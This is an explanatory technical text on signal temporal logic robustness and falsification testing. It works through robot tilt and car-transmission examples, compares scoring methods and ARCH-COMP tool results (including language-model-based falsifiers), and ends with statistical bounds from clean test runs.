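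For G[0,4](tilt ≤ 45), the margins (45 minus the tilt) on the balancing trace are 40, 33, 21, 7, 15, 31, 39, 42 and 43 degrees, so the robustness is their minimum, +7.

In the recovery rule, G[0,2](tilt > 20 → F[0,w](tilt ≤ 10)), the implication means "the tilt is at most 20 now, or it is at most 10 at some point within the deadline", so the implication's value is the larger of two margins. One is 20 minus the current tilt, and the other is the largest value of 10 minus the tilt within the deadline.

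| Time t (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt (degrees) | 5 | 12 | 24 | 38 | 30 |
| 20 − tilt | 15 | 8 | −4 | −18 | −10 |
| Best 10 − tilt within 1 s | 5 | −2 | −14 | −4 | 4 |
| **Bracket for w = 1 s** | 15 | 8 | −4 | −4 | 4 |
| Best 10 − tilt within 2 s | 5 | −2 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| **Bracket for w = 2 s** | 15 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

G takes the smallest value in each bold row, so the robustness is −4 with a one-second deadline and +4 with a two-second deadline. The +4 comes from the 6-degree sample at 3 seconds, which is 4 degrees below the recovery angle. The −4 comes from both the tilt at 1 second, which is 4 degrees above the angle that starts the clock, and the tilt at 2.5 seconds, which is 4 degrees above the recovery angle. Lowering both samples by 4 degrees would make the run pass with the one-second deadline.

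The rule (tilt ≤ 45) U[2,4] (tilt ≤ 10) shows how to compute robustness for "until". Ending the wait at 3 seconds gives a value of 4, the smaller of the 4-degree recovery margin and the 7-degree margin at peak tilt. Ending it at 3.5 or 4 seconds gives 7. The robustness is the largest of these values, +7.

### What the sign and the size guarantee

A run with positive robustness satisfies the rule, and a run with negative robustness breaks it. Researchers call this soundness. It holds because the robustness of "and" and G is the smallest of several values, which is positive exactly when all of them are, while the robustness of "or" and F is the largest, which is positive exactly when at least one is. If the robustness is zero, its sign doesn't settle whether the run satisfies the rule.

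A robustness of exactly zero does not show whether a run satisfies the rule. A run that peaks at 45 degrees keeps "tilt ≤ 45" and breaks "tilt < 45", but its robustness is 0 for both formulas because both margins are 45 minus the tilt. *Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) counts zero as a pass, while the search program modified in *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification* (Akazaki and Hasuo, 2015) counts it as a failure. A tester who gets a zero should check the ordinary true-or-false verdict.

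Any signal that differs from the recorded one by less than the size of the robustness at every sample gets the same result. If the robustness is +7, every signal less than 7 degrees from the recorded tilt at every sample also keeps the rule, and if it is −4, every signal less than 4 degrees away also breaks it. If the tilt sensor can be wrong by up to 5 degrees, sensor error can't explain the pass on the 45-degree rule, but it could explain the pass on the two-second recovery rule, where the robustness is only +4.

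Donzé and Maler state this guarantee in terms of μ, which matters when a predicate combines several sensors. For tilt + 0.2 × rate ≤ 45, errors of 2 degrees in tilt and 15 degrees per second in rate can together change μ by 5. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) gives the related result that, under suitable conditions, robustness is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the largest change in the signal.

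Fainekos and Pappas also apply the guarantee to groups of runs. If every run from a nearby starting position stays within a distance δ of the recorded one, and the robustness is greater than δ, they all keep the rule. The tester has to establish δ separately, from a model of the robot. A balancing robot is unstable, so a slightly harder push might change the tilt by much more than 7 degrees, and a robustness of +7 doesn't rule this out.

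The recursive calculation can underestimate the true distance. In one of Fainekos and Pappas's examples, a signal stays at 0 and must always lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together these ranges cover −2 to 2, so the signal could move by almost 2 in either direction without breaking the rule. The calculated robustness is only 1, because 0 is 1 away from the nearest edge of each range. Writing the rule as a single range from −2 to 2 gives the correct value of 2. Two formulas with the same meaning can therefore have different calculated robustness.

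The calculation can even give zero for a rule that no signal can break, such as "the lean is at least 0 or at most 0" when the robot is exactly upright. The guarantee about nearby signals still holds when the value is an underestimate. Fainekos and Pappas prove that the value is exact if the run keeps the rule and the formula uses only "and" and G, with predicates measured as distances. The +7 for the 45-degree rule is therefore the true distance.

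### Choosing the units

Suppose the rule also limits the robot's speed:

G[0,4](tilt ≤ 45 and speed ≤ 2),

with speed in metres per second. The robot's tilt peaks at 38 degrees and its speed at 1.5, so the margins are 7 degrees and 0.5 metres per second. The smaller number is 0.5, so speed determines the robustness. If the software records tilt in radians, the 7 degrees become 0.12, and tilt determines it.

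The choice of unit doesn't affect the verdict, but it can change how runs compare. With tilt in degrees, the peak tilt could rise from 38 to 44 without affecting the robustness, because the tilt margin would still be 1, which is larger than the speed margin. With tilt in radians, the top speed could rise from 1.5 to 1.87 without affecting the robustness, because the tilt margin would still be the smaller one. Even with one signal, writing "tilt ≤ 45" as "2 × tilt ≤ 90" doubles the robustness.

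Margins in different units are usually compared by dividing each by a reference value, but reasonable choices of reference can give different results. As a share of each limit, the tilt margin is 7/45 = 0.16 and the speed margin is 0.5/2 = 0.25, so tilt is closer to its limit. If the sensors are accurate to 1 degree and 0.1 metres per second, the margins are 7 and 5 times the sensor error, so speed is closer. Dividing by sensor error is better for checking whether bad measurements could have changed the verdict. Neither method accounts for a fall being more serious than a speed violation, so the rules would also need weights or a rank order to reflect that.

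True-or-false propositions have no natural margin, so Akazaki and Hasuo give them the values 1 and −1. If the rule also required "motor on", its robustness could never exceed 1, and the result would no longer show the 7-degree tilt margin. A test report should therefore list each margin in its own unit, next to any combined number.

### What the worst moment hides

The robustness of a G formula depends only on the worst moment, an effect known as masking. A robot whose lean briefly peaks at 38 degrees and one that leans at 38 degrees for the whole four seconds both get +7. A robot that exceeds the 45-degree limit for a single sample, at 50 degrees, gets −5, the same as one that stays at 50 degrees throughout.

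The robustness of an F formula depends only on the best moment in the window. Donzé and Maler illustrate this with three signals that must become positive within a window. One is positive for most of the window, another has a short spike, and the third becomes positive just before the deadline. All three reach the same maximum, so they have the same robustness. A slight delay would make the third signal miss the deadline, but its positive robustness doesn't reflect this.

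Masking also occurs between the parts of a rule. A robot that stays at 2 degrees has a robustness of +18 on the recovery rule, because its tilt stays 18 degrees below the angle that triggers the recovery requirement. The robot that leaned to 38 degrees and recovered has only +4. Ranking runs by robustness would therefore put the first run, which satisfies the rule vacuously, above the run in which the robot recovered.

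Robustness doesn't measure the probability of a failure either. Suppose one robot peaks at 38 degrees in every run, for a robustness of +7. Another peaks at 20 degrees in 99 runs out of 100 and topples to 90 degrees in the other. The second robot has the higher average robustness, (99 × 25 − 45)/100 = 24.3, even though it is the only one that falls.

Robustness also does not measure harm. If a rule limits tilt to 45 degrees, a robot that topples onto a cushion at 90 degrees scores −45, while one that leans to 50 degrees and spills boiling water on someone scores −5. Accounting for the spill requires a separate rule.

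### Measuring time instead of tilt

Donzé and Maler's time robustness measures how many seconds events could shift without changing the verdict. For delays, a predicate's value at a given moment is how long it has been true, or minus how long it has been false. For events that come early, the time is measured forwards from that moment instead. The values then combine through the same minimums and maximums as before.

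On the balancing trace, the recovery takes exactly two seconds, so the time robustness against delay is 0 with a two-second deadline. A deadline of 2.5 seconds would leave half a second to spare. The tilt robustness of +4 doesn't show how tight the two-second deadline was.

The result also depends on which events shift. If the whole run starts half a second later, the recovery still takes two seconds and the robot keeps the rule, but if only the recovery is late, the robot breaks it. *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) calls the first case a synchronous shift and the second an asynchronous shift. It proves that the asynchronous robustness value is never larger in magnitude than the synchronous one. The asynchronous value is more informative for several robots with separate delays, but designing a controller around it takes more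 computation.

Unlike the usual kind of robustness, time robustness doesn't measure how close a signal comes to its threshold. The robot never crosses 45 degrees on the trace, so its time robustness on that rule would be the same whether it peaked at 2 degrees or at 44.

### Averages and sums

Using a plain average of the margins to avoid masking loses soundness, because the average can be positive even when the run breaks the rule. The nine margins for the 45-degree rule average 30.1. If the peak had been 60 degrees instead of 38, the average would still be 27.7, although the robot would have fallen.

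Akazaki and Hasuo avoid this by keeping positive and negative scores separate, so they can't cancel out. They also add averaged versions of the temporal operators. Their example is an airbag that must open within 10 milliseconds of heavy braking. An ordinary F gives the same robustness whether the airbag opens after 1 millisecond or 9.99. The averaged F tracks the best value so far and averages it over the window, which gives 0.9 for the fast airbag and 0.001 for the slow one. For G, they keep the ordinary operator for the required period and add an averaged one for the time afterwards, so a system scores higher if it keeps the condition longer than required.

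Lidén Eddeland, Claessen and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, use an additive score. They store the verdict separately from the size of the margin, which also solves the problem of zero. If two conditions both hold with margins x and y, the margin of "x and y" is

1/(1/x + 1/y),

the formula for electrical resistors in parallel. If both fail, their margins add up. If only one fails, its margin counts alone. G applies the same rule to all the samples in its window and adjusts for the time between them.

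Arithmetic-geometric mean (AGM) robustness, from *Arithmetic Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, uses margins scaled to lie between −1 and 1. If all n margins m₁, …, mₙ under a G are positive, the score is

((1 + m₁) × … × (1 + mₙ))^(1/n) − 1.

If any margin is negative, the score is the average of all the margins after setting the positive ones to zero.

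The table compares these scores for G[0,4](tilt ≤ 45) on the usual trace and three altered traces. The first altered trace has a tilt of 38 degrees at 1.5 and 2 seconds, the second has 60 degrees at 1.5 seconds only, and the third has 60 degrees at both times. For AGM, we divide each margin by 45. A minus sign on an additive score means the trace breaks the rule.

| Score | Usual trace | 38 degrees twice | 60 degrees once | 60 degrees twice |
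|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard robustness | 7 | 7 | −15 | −15 |
| Plain average | 30.1 | 29.2 | 27.7 | 24.3 |
| Additive | 4.8 | 4.1 | −7.5 | −15 |
| AGM | 0.645 | 0.619 | −0.037 | −0.074 |

The additive and AGM scores have the right sign and distinguish a brief lean from a longer one, but they no longer guarantee anything about nearby signals. Suppose one robot leans at 42 degrees for all nine samples and another leans at 15 degrees except for one sample at 44. Their additive scores are 0.67 and 1.58, so the second robot looks safer, although a change of just over 1 degree would make it break the rule. Writing the same condition twice also changes the additive score, turning a margin of 7 into 1/(1/7 + 1/7) = 3.5.

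AGM gives a robot that topples to 60 degrees for one sample a score of −0.037, which someone could easily mistake for a near miss. AGM helps programs that plan movements because every moment affects the score. *Quantitative temporal logic for safe and robust planning, learning, and control*, a 2026 dissertation from Boston University, reports that planners using AGM found workable plans where planners using standard robustness failed.

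### Smooth approximations

Some programs improve a controller by working out which small change would raise its robustness fastest. Minimums and maximums cause trouble here because the answer can change abruptly when a different moment becomes the worst one. *Smooth Operator* therefore replaces them with smooth functions that can come as close to the exact values as the user wants. A common smooth maximum of the margins m₁, …, mₙ is

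(1/k) × ln(e^(k m₁) + … + e^(k mₙ)),

where a larger k gives a closer approximation.

The smooth maximum is never below the true maximum, so it can make a failed run look like a pass. Suppose a robot must get down to 10 degrees and the record has three samples, all at 11 degrees. The true robustness is −1. With k = 1, the smooth version gives −1 + ln 3, or about +0.10. With k = 10, it gives about −0.89, which has the right sign. However, a larger k also brings back the abrupt changes.

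*A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin, 2020) instead uses a weighted average that gives larger margins more weight and never exceeds the true maximum. A positive result therefore means that the run satisfies the rule, but a run can satisfy it and still get a negative result. For margins of 0.1 and −0.5 with k = 1, the weighted average is −0.11, while the true maximum is 0.1.

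Other smooth scores are meant to make controllers easier to compute. For example, *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2016) introduces an averaged robustness, and *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Haghighi, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2019) introduces a cumulative one. A tester who only scores finished runs doesn't need an approximation, because the exact minimum and maximum are easy to compute.

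### Errors in tilt and time together

A real run can differ from the recorded one in both tilt and timing. Calculating robustness to each separately and reporting both numbers overstates what the run can withstand. For example, F[2,4](tilt ≤ 10) requires the robot to be upright at some moment between 2 and 4 seconds. On the balancing trace, its robustness is 8 degrees because the tilt at 4 seconds is 2 degrees. If the tilts are exact, the run can shift by up to 1 second in either direction and still pass. But it can't withstand an 8-degree error and a one-second delay together.

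| Largest time shift (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest tilt error it can withstand as well (degrees) | 8 | 7 | 4 |

With a one-second delay, the window ends at the sample originally at 3 seconds, when the tilt was 6 degrees, so only 4 degrees of margin are left.

*Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning* (Schön and Lindemann, 2026) defines robustness as this whole set of pairs. A pair belongs to the set if neither of its numbers could be larger without making the other smaller. Donzé and Maler had already proposed calculating time robustness separately for each required margin. Schön and Lindemann's definition instead covers the errors in value and time that a signal can withstand jointly, including delays that differ between its components.

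They applied it to a simulated flight of an F-16 fighter jet that had to avoid a no-fly zone, leave a threat area by a deadline and climb from below 1,600 feet to above 1,800 within a set period. For time shifts of less than 30 steps, the climb requirement limited how much position error the flight could withstand. For larger shifts, the deadline for leaving the threat area did. Standard robustness assumes no time shift, so it would have identified only the climb as the limit.

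A set of pairs doesn't always rank two runs, because one may withstand larger tilt errors and the other longer delays. The set is also empty for every run that breaks the rule, so a near miss and a bad fall give the same result. Finding the exact set takes a lot of computation. Schön and Lindemann's faster method took about 70 seconds for the flight, but it can underestimate what a run withstands.

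### How much the choice of score matters

Lidén Eddeland and colleagues tested whether the choice of score changes what a search for failures finds. Their program ran up to 1,000 simulations per attempt and used the score of each run to choose the next input. They compared standard robustness, the additive score and a constant score. The constant score was 100 for every pass and −100 for every failure, so it gave the search no guidance. The table shows how many of 20 attempts found a failure.

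| System and rule | Standard | Additive | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car transmission: a timed sequence of gears | 4 | 15 | 4 |
| Car transmission: each gear stays engaged for 1 second | 12 | 4 | 13 |
| Signal converter: three internal values stay between −1 and 1, input within ±0.35 | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| The same converter and rule, input within ±0.45 | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Switched system: output never negative, threshold 0.9 | 3 | 3 | 20 |

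No score was best in every setting. For the converter, the ranking of the scores reversed when only the permitted input range changed, so the best score depends on more than the formula and the system. With 20 attempts per setting, small differences could be due to chance, but a gap such as 3 versus 20 is very unlikely to be.

Lidén Eddeland and colleagues designed the switched system to mislead the search. It has two inputs between 0 and 1, and it fails only when both are at least 0.9. Everywhere else, the output grows as the inputs grow. The robustness is 4 when both inputs are 0 and about 14 when both are 0.89, just outside the failing region. A program that searches for lower robustness therefore moves away from the failure, while random inputs land in the failing region about once in 100 tries.

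Sometimes the formula needs to change as well as the score. On the car transmission, with each of the three scores, the search found no failures of the rule "don't reach fourth gear within 4 seconds" in 20 attempts. Akazaki and Hasuo also found none on the same benchmark when they used standard robustness. They then added an averaged condition over the period from 4 to 10 seconds, so that a run that reached fourth gear at 5 seconds scored lower than one that reached it at 9. With this condition, the search found a failure in 17 of 20 attempts.

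## Searching for a run that breaks the rule

Falsification looks for a run that breaks the rule by simulating the system repeatedly and using the robustness of earlier runs to choose the next input.

The search has five steps:

1. Describe the input by a few numbers. For the balancing robot, the numbers might be the time and force of a single push, each within an agreed range.
2. Simulate the system with this input and record the trace.
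3. Compute the robustness of the trace.
4. Choose new numbers, taking the earlier results into account.
5. Stop when the robustness falls below zero or the budget of simulations runs out.

A run with negative robustness is a counterexample, which the tester can replay and study. The first step limits what the search can find. If the numbers describe only one push, the search cannot find a case where two well-timed pushes topple the robot.

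### A speed limit that lasts twenty seconds

One of the ARCH-COMP rules for the automatic transmission model, AT1, limits a car's speed:

G[0,20](speed ≤ 120).

The search controls the throttle, from 0 to 100, and the brake, from 0 to 325. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* gives an example in which seven numbers set the throttle at evenly spaced times over 50 seconds and three set the brake. A smooth curve fills in the values between them. Each input is therefore a list of ten numbers, and the robustness is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds.

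| Input (no braking in either) | Highest speed from 0 to 20 s | Robustness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full throttle at 0, 8.3 and 16.7 s, none from 25 s | 119.6 | +0.4 | keeps the rule |
| Full throttle throughout | 120.2 | −0.2 | breaks the rule |

The first car also exceeds 120, but only just after the window closes. Both cars reach their highest speed in the window at 20 seconds, while they are still accelerating. Both runs would break the rule if the window were slightly longer and keep it if the window were slightly shorter. This window has no special connection to road safety. According to Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2021), in *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report*, the organisers chose the numbers in the transmission rules to make the search somewhat difficult.

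The method used to fill in the throttle curve between settings also affects the car's speed. The two inputs have the same throttle settings until 16.7 seconds, and the next setting comes at 25 seconds, after the window has closed. Their speeds differ at 20 seconds because the throttle in the first input follows a smooth curve and is already closing by then.

AT1 is hard to break by chance, because the throttle has to be almost fully open and the brake almost fully released for the whole 20 seconds. In *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), random sampling failed in all ten attempts of 1,500 simulations each. But the rule is easy to break with extreme values. If each of the ten numbers is either zero or its maximum, there are 1,024 possible inputs. Every input with full throttle at the first four times and no brake at the first two breaks AT1, and these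 make up one in 64 of the total.

### Ways to choose the next input

Random sampling ignores earlier results and serves as the baseline for other methods. Evolutionary methods keep a group of inputs, make variations of those with the lowest robustness, and repeat. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model that predicts the robustness of untried inputs, then tries inputs whose predicted robustness is low or very uncertain. Surrogate methods learn a fast approximation of the system from some simulations and search that instead. They then check any failure against the original simulator and, if it doesn't occur there, use the result to improve the approximation. Tree search splits the choice of input into smaller decisions, such as the throttle setting in each time period, and spends more simulations on promising branches.

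Many programs try simple inputs first. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (2018) observes that simple, coarse inputs often solve typical falsification problems immediately or after small changes. Breach, a widely used falsification program, began its 2021 competition runs with up to 64 inputs made only of extreme values. It then added other samples to make 100 and started a more careful search from the best of them. Ernst and colleagues point out that a problem is probably easy if Breach consistently breaks the rule within those 100 simulations.

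### A language model as the search program

In September 2026, *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* introduced LLM-Falsifier, which uses a language model to propose each input. A language model may already have learned that opening the throttle makes a car go faster, whereas a numerical search has to establish this by trial and error.

The prompt contains the formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and up to ten recent attempts. For each attempt, it gives the input, the robustness, some values of the output signals, and the critical time, which is the moment that determined the robustness. For the near miss on AT1, the critical time is 20 seconds, when the speed was 119.6. The model replies with ten numbers, and the program runs a simulation with them as input and adds the result to the next prompt.

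The main experiment ran LLM-Falsifier with OpenAI's gpt-5-mini on 21 rules from five ARCH-COMP systems, with ten attempts per rule. It compared the results with those of the tools from the 2025 competition, which included surrogate methods (ARIsTEO, FlexiFal and FReaK), Bayesian optimisation (Ψ-TaLiRo), tree search (ForeSee), simulated annealing with partly hand-written scores (ATheNA) and a tool that learns a finite-state model of the system (FalCAuN). The ranking was by number of successful attempts, then by average number of simulations. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 rules, including two ties, although it was limited to 100 simulations per attempt and the others to 1,500. For six rules, including AT1, it found a run that broke the rule on the first simulation in every attempt.

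A smaller model, gpt-5-nano, then tried to break the same rules with different amounts of information in the prompt. The table shows how many of ten attempts succeeded and, in brackets, the average number of simulations per successful attempt. AT6b requires the car's speed to stay below 50 for the first 8 seconds if its engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) for 30 seconds. CC5 is a rule about the distances between cars that follow one another.

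| Information in the prompt | AT1 | AT6b | CC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier inputs and their robustness | 9 (25.2) | 5 (60.2) | 10 (12.0) |
| The above, plus the formula and signal names | 10 (1.4) | 9 (50.7) | 5 (59.0) |
| The above, plus output values | 10 (1.4) | 10 (14.2) | 4 (49.5) |
| The above, plus the critical time | 10 (1.2) | 10 (9.3) | 7 (29.0) |

On AT1, the formula and names accounted for almost all of the improvement. On AT6b, the output values helped most, probably because the model has to raise the car's speed without raising the engine speed too far. On CC5, the extra information made the search worse.

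Not every first-guess success came from reasoning about the system. The smaller model also broke one of the six rules, NNx, on the first simulation when the prompt contained neither the formula nor any names. Random sampling never broke this rule in the same setting. This is plausibly because language models tend to propose regular inputs, such as a constant value, which random sampling almost never produces. The competition has also published falsifying inputs since 2021, so the models may have seen solutions during training.

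LLM-Falsifier never broke four of the rules and broke a fifth in only one attempt, while FReaK broke all five in every attempt. LLM-Falsifier is also slow. With gpt-5-mini, each step on the car model took 82 seconds on average. Lidén Eddeland, Donzé and colleagues (2020), in *Industrial Temporal Logic Specifications for Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, report 0.26 seconds for one simulation of a similar car model. At these speeds, LLM-Falsifier would need over six minutes for the 4.7 simulations it averages on AT6b, while random sampling would need about one minute for its 251. This comparison is rough because the computers and the lengths of the simulated runs differed, but it suggests that a language model is most useful when each simulation takes minutes or hours.

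### The 2026 competition

Eight tools took part in the 2026 falsification competition, including GLLMPro, a second tool that uses a language model. The table has the same format as the previous one and shows results from Khandait and colleagues for inputs that change in steps, at most once every 5 seconds. AT51 requires the car to stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after each shift into that gear.

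| Method | AT1 | AT51 | AT6b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 | 10 (21) | 10 (472) |
| ARIsTEO: surrogate model | 0 | 10 (14) | 4 (982) |
| ATheNA: partly hand-written scores | 0 | 10 (86) | 9 (294) |
| CRLFal: reinforcement learning | 10 (31) | 10 (41) | 10 (53) |
| ForeSee: tree search | 8 (473) | 10 (34) | 10 (252) |
| GLLMPro: language model | 10 (1) | 10 (36) | 9 (317) |
| Ψ-TaLiRo: Bayesian optimisation | 5 (1,132) | 10 (10) | 6 (782) |

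Khandait and colleagues don't name a winner because no tool was best overall and some needed tuning for each rule. Ψ-TaLiRo's figures are also not quite comparable with the other tools' figures, because it had to split each budget of 1,500 simulations among all ten transmission rules.

With GPT-5, GLLMPro broke AT1 on its first guess but wasn't much better than random sampling on AT6b. Its prompts included the robustness of earlier attempts but apparently not the output signals, which LLM-Falsifier's prompts did include. This is consistent with the effect of output values in the earlier experiment, but the two tools also used different models and input formats.

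On AT6b, ARIsTEO and Ψ-TaLiRo succeeded less often than random sampling. Robustness can be a poor guide for the search, often because of the rule's form.

### How the form of a rule affects the search

Gears are whole numbers, so AT51's robustness score takes only a few fixed values, such as 0.5. A run in which first gear lasts 2.6 seconds gets the same score as one in which it lasts 10 seconds, even though the first is closer to a violation, so the score can't guide the search toward one. LLM-Falsifier, using smooth inputs, failed on AT51 in all ten attempts.

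One remedy is to give the search a different score. *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions* (2022) introduces ATheNA, which combines robustness with a score that an engineer writes by hand. For AT51 in the 2026 competition, its developers used only the handwritten score, which rewarded inputs with strong braking and with early throttle settings close to 35%, 0% and 50%. When participants could choose their own input format, ATheNA broke the rule in five of ten attempts, compared with one for random sampling. However, the developers had studied the model to write this score, so it already included some information about which inputs break the rule.

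A tester can also record how long each period in first gear lasted and require every period to be at least 2.5 seconds. A run whose shortest period was 2.6 seconds then scores 0.1, and one whose shortest was 10 seconds scores 7.5. The search can use these scores to compare how close each run came to breaking the rule.

Implications are hard to break when the trigger rarely occurs. Suppose the balancing robot must satisfy the recovery rule with the two-second deadline, G[0,2](tilt > 20 → F[0,2](tilt ≤ 10)), and always returns to 2 degrees in time. If the robot leans to 5 degrees, the robustness is 15. At 12 degrees the robustness is 8, and at 40 degrees it is still 8, because the recovery margin of 10 − 2 = 8 is the larger of the two margins in the implication. Harder pushes don't lower the robustness further until they slow the recovery.

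With a true-or-false trigger, such as "the emergency mode is on", the score may give no guidance, because every run without an emergency passes vacuously and can get the same score. It then makes sense to search in two stages. The tester first tries to falsify G(not emergency) to find a run that switches the emergency mode on, and then varies that run to break the full rule.

AT6b combines a difficult trigger with mismatched units. Its robustness is the larger of two numbers: the peak engine speed minus 3,000, and 50 minus the car's highest speed in the first 8 seconds. A run that peaks at 3,500 rpm and a speed of 45 scores 500, the larger of 500 and 5. Raising the car's speed to 49 wouldn't change this score. The search can lower it only by slowing the engine, which usually slows the car as well. At 2,000 rpm and a speed of 20, the score is 30 and depends only on the car's speed, so the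 search has to speed the car up again without letting the engine reach 3,000 rpm.

The masking described earlier can also direct the search at the wrong part of a conjunction. Consider a rule that combines AT1 with AT2, which keeps the engine below 4,750 rpm for the first 10 seconds. A run with a top speed of 100 and a peak of 4,000 rpm has a margin of 20 for AT1 and 750 for AT2. The score is the smaller margin, 20, so the search moves toward higher speeds, even though AT2 is much easier to break. In the 2026 competition, random sampling broke AT2 in all ten attempts, after 19 simulations on average, and never broke AT1.

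*Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) avoids comparing the robustness of different parts of a rule. Its program treats the parts like slot machines with unknown payouts. At each step it picks one part to work on, usually the one on which it has made the most progress, and occasionally tries the other. It measures progress as the proportion by which the search has reduced that part's robustness. A drop from 80 to 40 in speed and a drop from 3,000 to 1,500 in rpm both count as 0.5, because the units cancel out.

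An implication needs an extra step, because a run must meet its condition and violate its conclusion at the same time. To attack "whenever the engine is above 4,000 rpm, the speed is above 20", the program can score the car's speed only at the moments when the engine is above 4,000 rpm. The method's performance hardly changed in tests that rescaled the speed signal by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, and it did better than Breach on ordinary benchmarks. ForeSee addresses the same problem with a tree search that chooses which parts of the formula to measure and which to treat as true or false. In the 2026 competition, ForeSee broke AT6b in every attempt, with about half as many simulations as random sampling.

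### Falsification at Volvo

Industrial rules can be much longer than AT1. Sato, An and colleagues (2024) point out in *Optimization-Based Model Checking and Trace Synthesis for Complex STL Specifications (Extended Version)* that falsification programs often perform poorly on complex formulas, even when the system is simple. Lidén Eddeland (2019) applied falsification to models from Volvo Cars in *Falsification of Signal-Based Specifications for Cyber-Physical Systems* and concluded that no general method would always work best. The tester has to identify which properties of the system matter for the search.

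Lidén Eddeland and colleagues later published 17 STL formulas with a structure similar to Volvo's own. To protect company information, they changed the formulas and adapted them to the public transmission model. The longest has 1,562 operators and takes 2.6 seconds to evaluate, ten times as long as simulating the car.

Lidén Eddeland and colleagues tested each formula on 100 inputs made of extreme values and 1,000 more varied ones. With the standard settings, which they had tuned to make violations possible but uncommon, between 2.5% and 34% of the inputs broke each formula. For seven formulas, only the varied inputs produced violations. With harder settings, they found no violations of five formulas and didn't know whether any existed. Because they chose the settings for the benchmark, these percentages don't measure how often Volvo's cars fail.

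The formulas also reflect Volvo's way of dealing with vacuous passes, which is to pair each safety rule with one or more activation rules. These serve the same purpose as the recovery rule's companion formula. For a speed limit of 120, the activation rule might require the car to exceed 100 at some point. A run that breaks the safety rule reveals a fault. A run that satisfies it and exceeds 100 is worth adding to the test suite, while a run that stays below 100 is of little interest. An activation rule also gives the search an intermediate goal if it can't break the safety rule.

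Volvo checks every requirement on every simulation, but a search that tries to break all of them at once has the same problem as any conjunction. In *Multi-Requirement Testing Using Focused Falsification*, Lidén Eddeland and Donzé target one requirement at a time and leave out the inputs that an earlier analysis found unlikely to affect it. For AT1, this could remove the throttle and brake settings for the end of the 50-second run, long after the rule's window ends.

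### When the search finds nothing

A failed search means the program found no violation with the given budget, input description and simulator. It doesn't prove that none exists.

A better search method may find a violation that others miss. One competition rule requires the pressure in a steam condenser to stay between 87 and 87.5 from 30 to 35 seconds into a run. None of the tools tested on this rule in 2026 found a run that breaks it. FReaK, which wasn't entered that year, had found one in all ten of its attempts in 2025, after 45 simulations on average.

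The input description can matter as much as the search method. Ψ-TaLiRo failed to break AT51 in ten attempts with smooth throttle and brake curves, but succeeded every time with inputs that change in steps, after about ten simulations on average. If the real throttle can change abruptly, a tester who tries only smooth curves could miss a fault that is easy to find. If it can't change abruptly, the violations from stepped inputs may never occur in practice.

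The simulator may lack the cause of a real failure or produce a failure that the real system wouldn't have. Even violations in a simulator need checking. In 2021, Ernst and colleagues introduced independent checks of the competition's falsifying inputs and found configuration errors and numerical discrepancies. In 2026, the checks still failed to confirm some of FalCAuN's results, partly because the tool ignores what happens between the points it observes. A violation as small as the −0.2 on AT1 could disappear with a slightly different simulator setting, so the tester should replay it before reporting a fault.

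The test report should therefore give the input ranges and format, the simulator version, the search method, the number of simulations, how many of them activated the rule, and the lowest robustness found. If the lowest robustness in a search on AT1 was +0.4, it would be worth running more simulations near the input that produced it before reporting that the car keeps to the limit.

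## From passing runs to a claim about the system

When a search for violations finds nothing, the tester still doesn't know how likely the robot is to fall in ordinary use. Random test runs can put an upper limit on that probability. A proof can rule out violations altogether, but only in a mathematical model of the robot.

### What 3,000 clean runs establish

Suppose the balancing robot makes 3,000 four-second runs with random pushes, and every run keeps G[0,4](tilt ≤ 45). Let p be the unknown probability that a run breaks the rule. If p is the same for every run and the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that the clean record leaves plausible:

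(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in the bound 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If n = 3,000 runs all pass, the tester can report with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of runs break the rule.

The 95% describes the test method. If the robot's true violation rate were above 0.1%, fewer than 1 in 20 batches of 3,000 runs would have no violations. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the robot's rate is below 0.1%, because that probability would also depend on how plausible each rate was before the test.

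One fall in the 3,000 runs raises the limit to about 0.16%. If the tester repairs the robot after the fall, the count restarts from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different robot. The tester also can't add runs from a falsification search, because the search program chose their inputs.

Vacuous passes have to be left out when calculating how often the robot fails to recover from a lean. If it leaned in only 300 of the 3,000 runs and recovered each time, the limit on that rate is 3/300, or 1%. The method also needs a final verdict on each run, so it can't test GF charger, because no finite run can show whether that rule holds. For a rule with a deadline, counting undecided runs as failures is the cautious choice.

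### From four seconds to an hour

An hour contains 900 four-second windows. If the robot falls in 0.1% of windows and the windows are independent, the probability of at least one fall in an hour is

1 − 0.999⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 59%.

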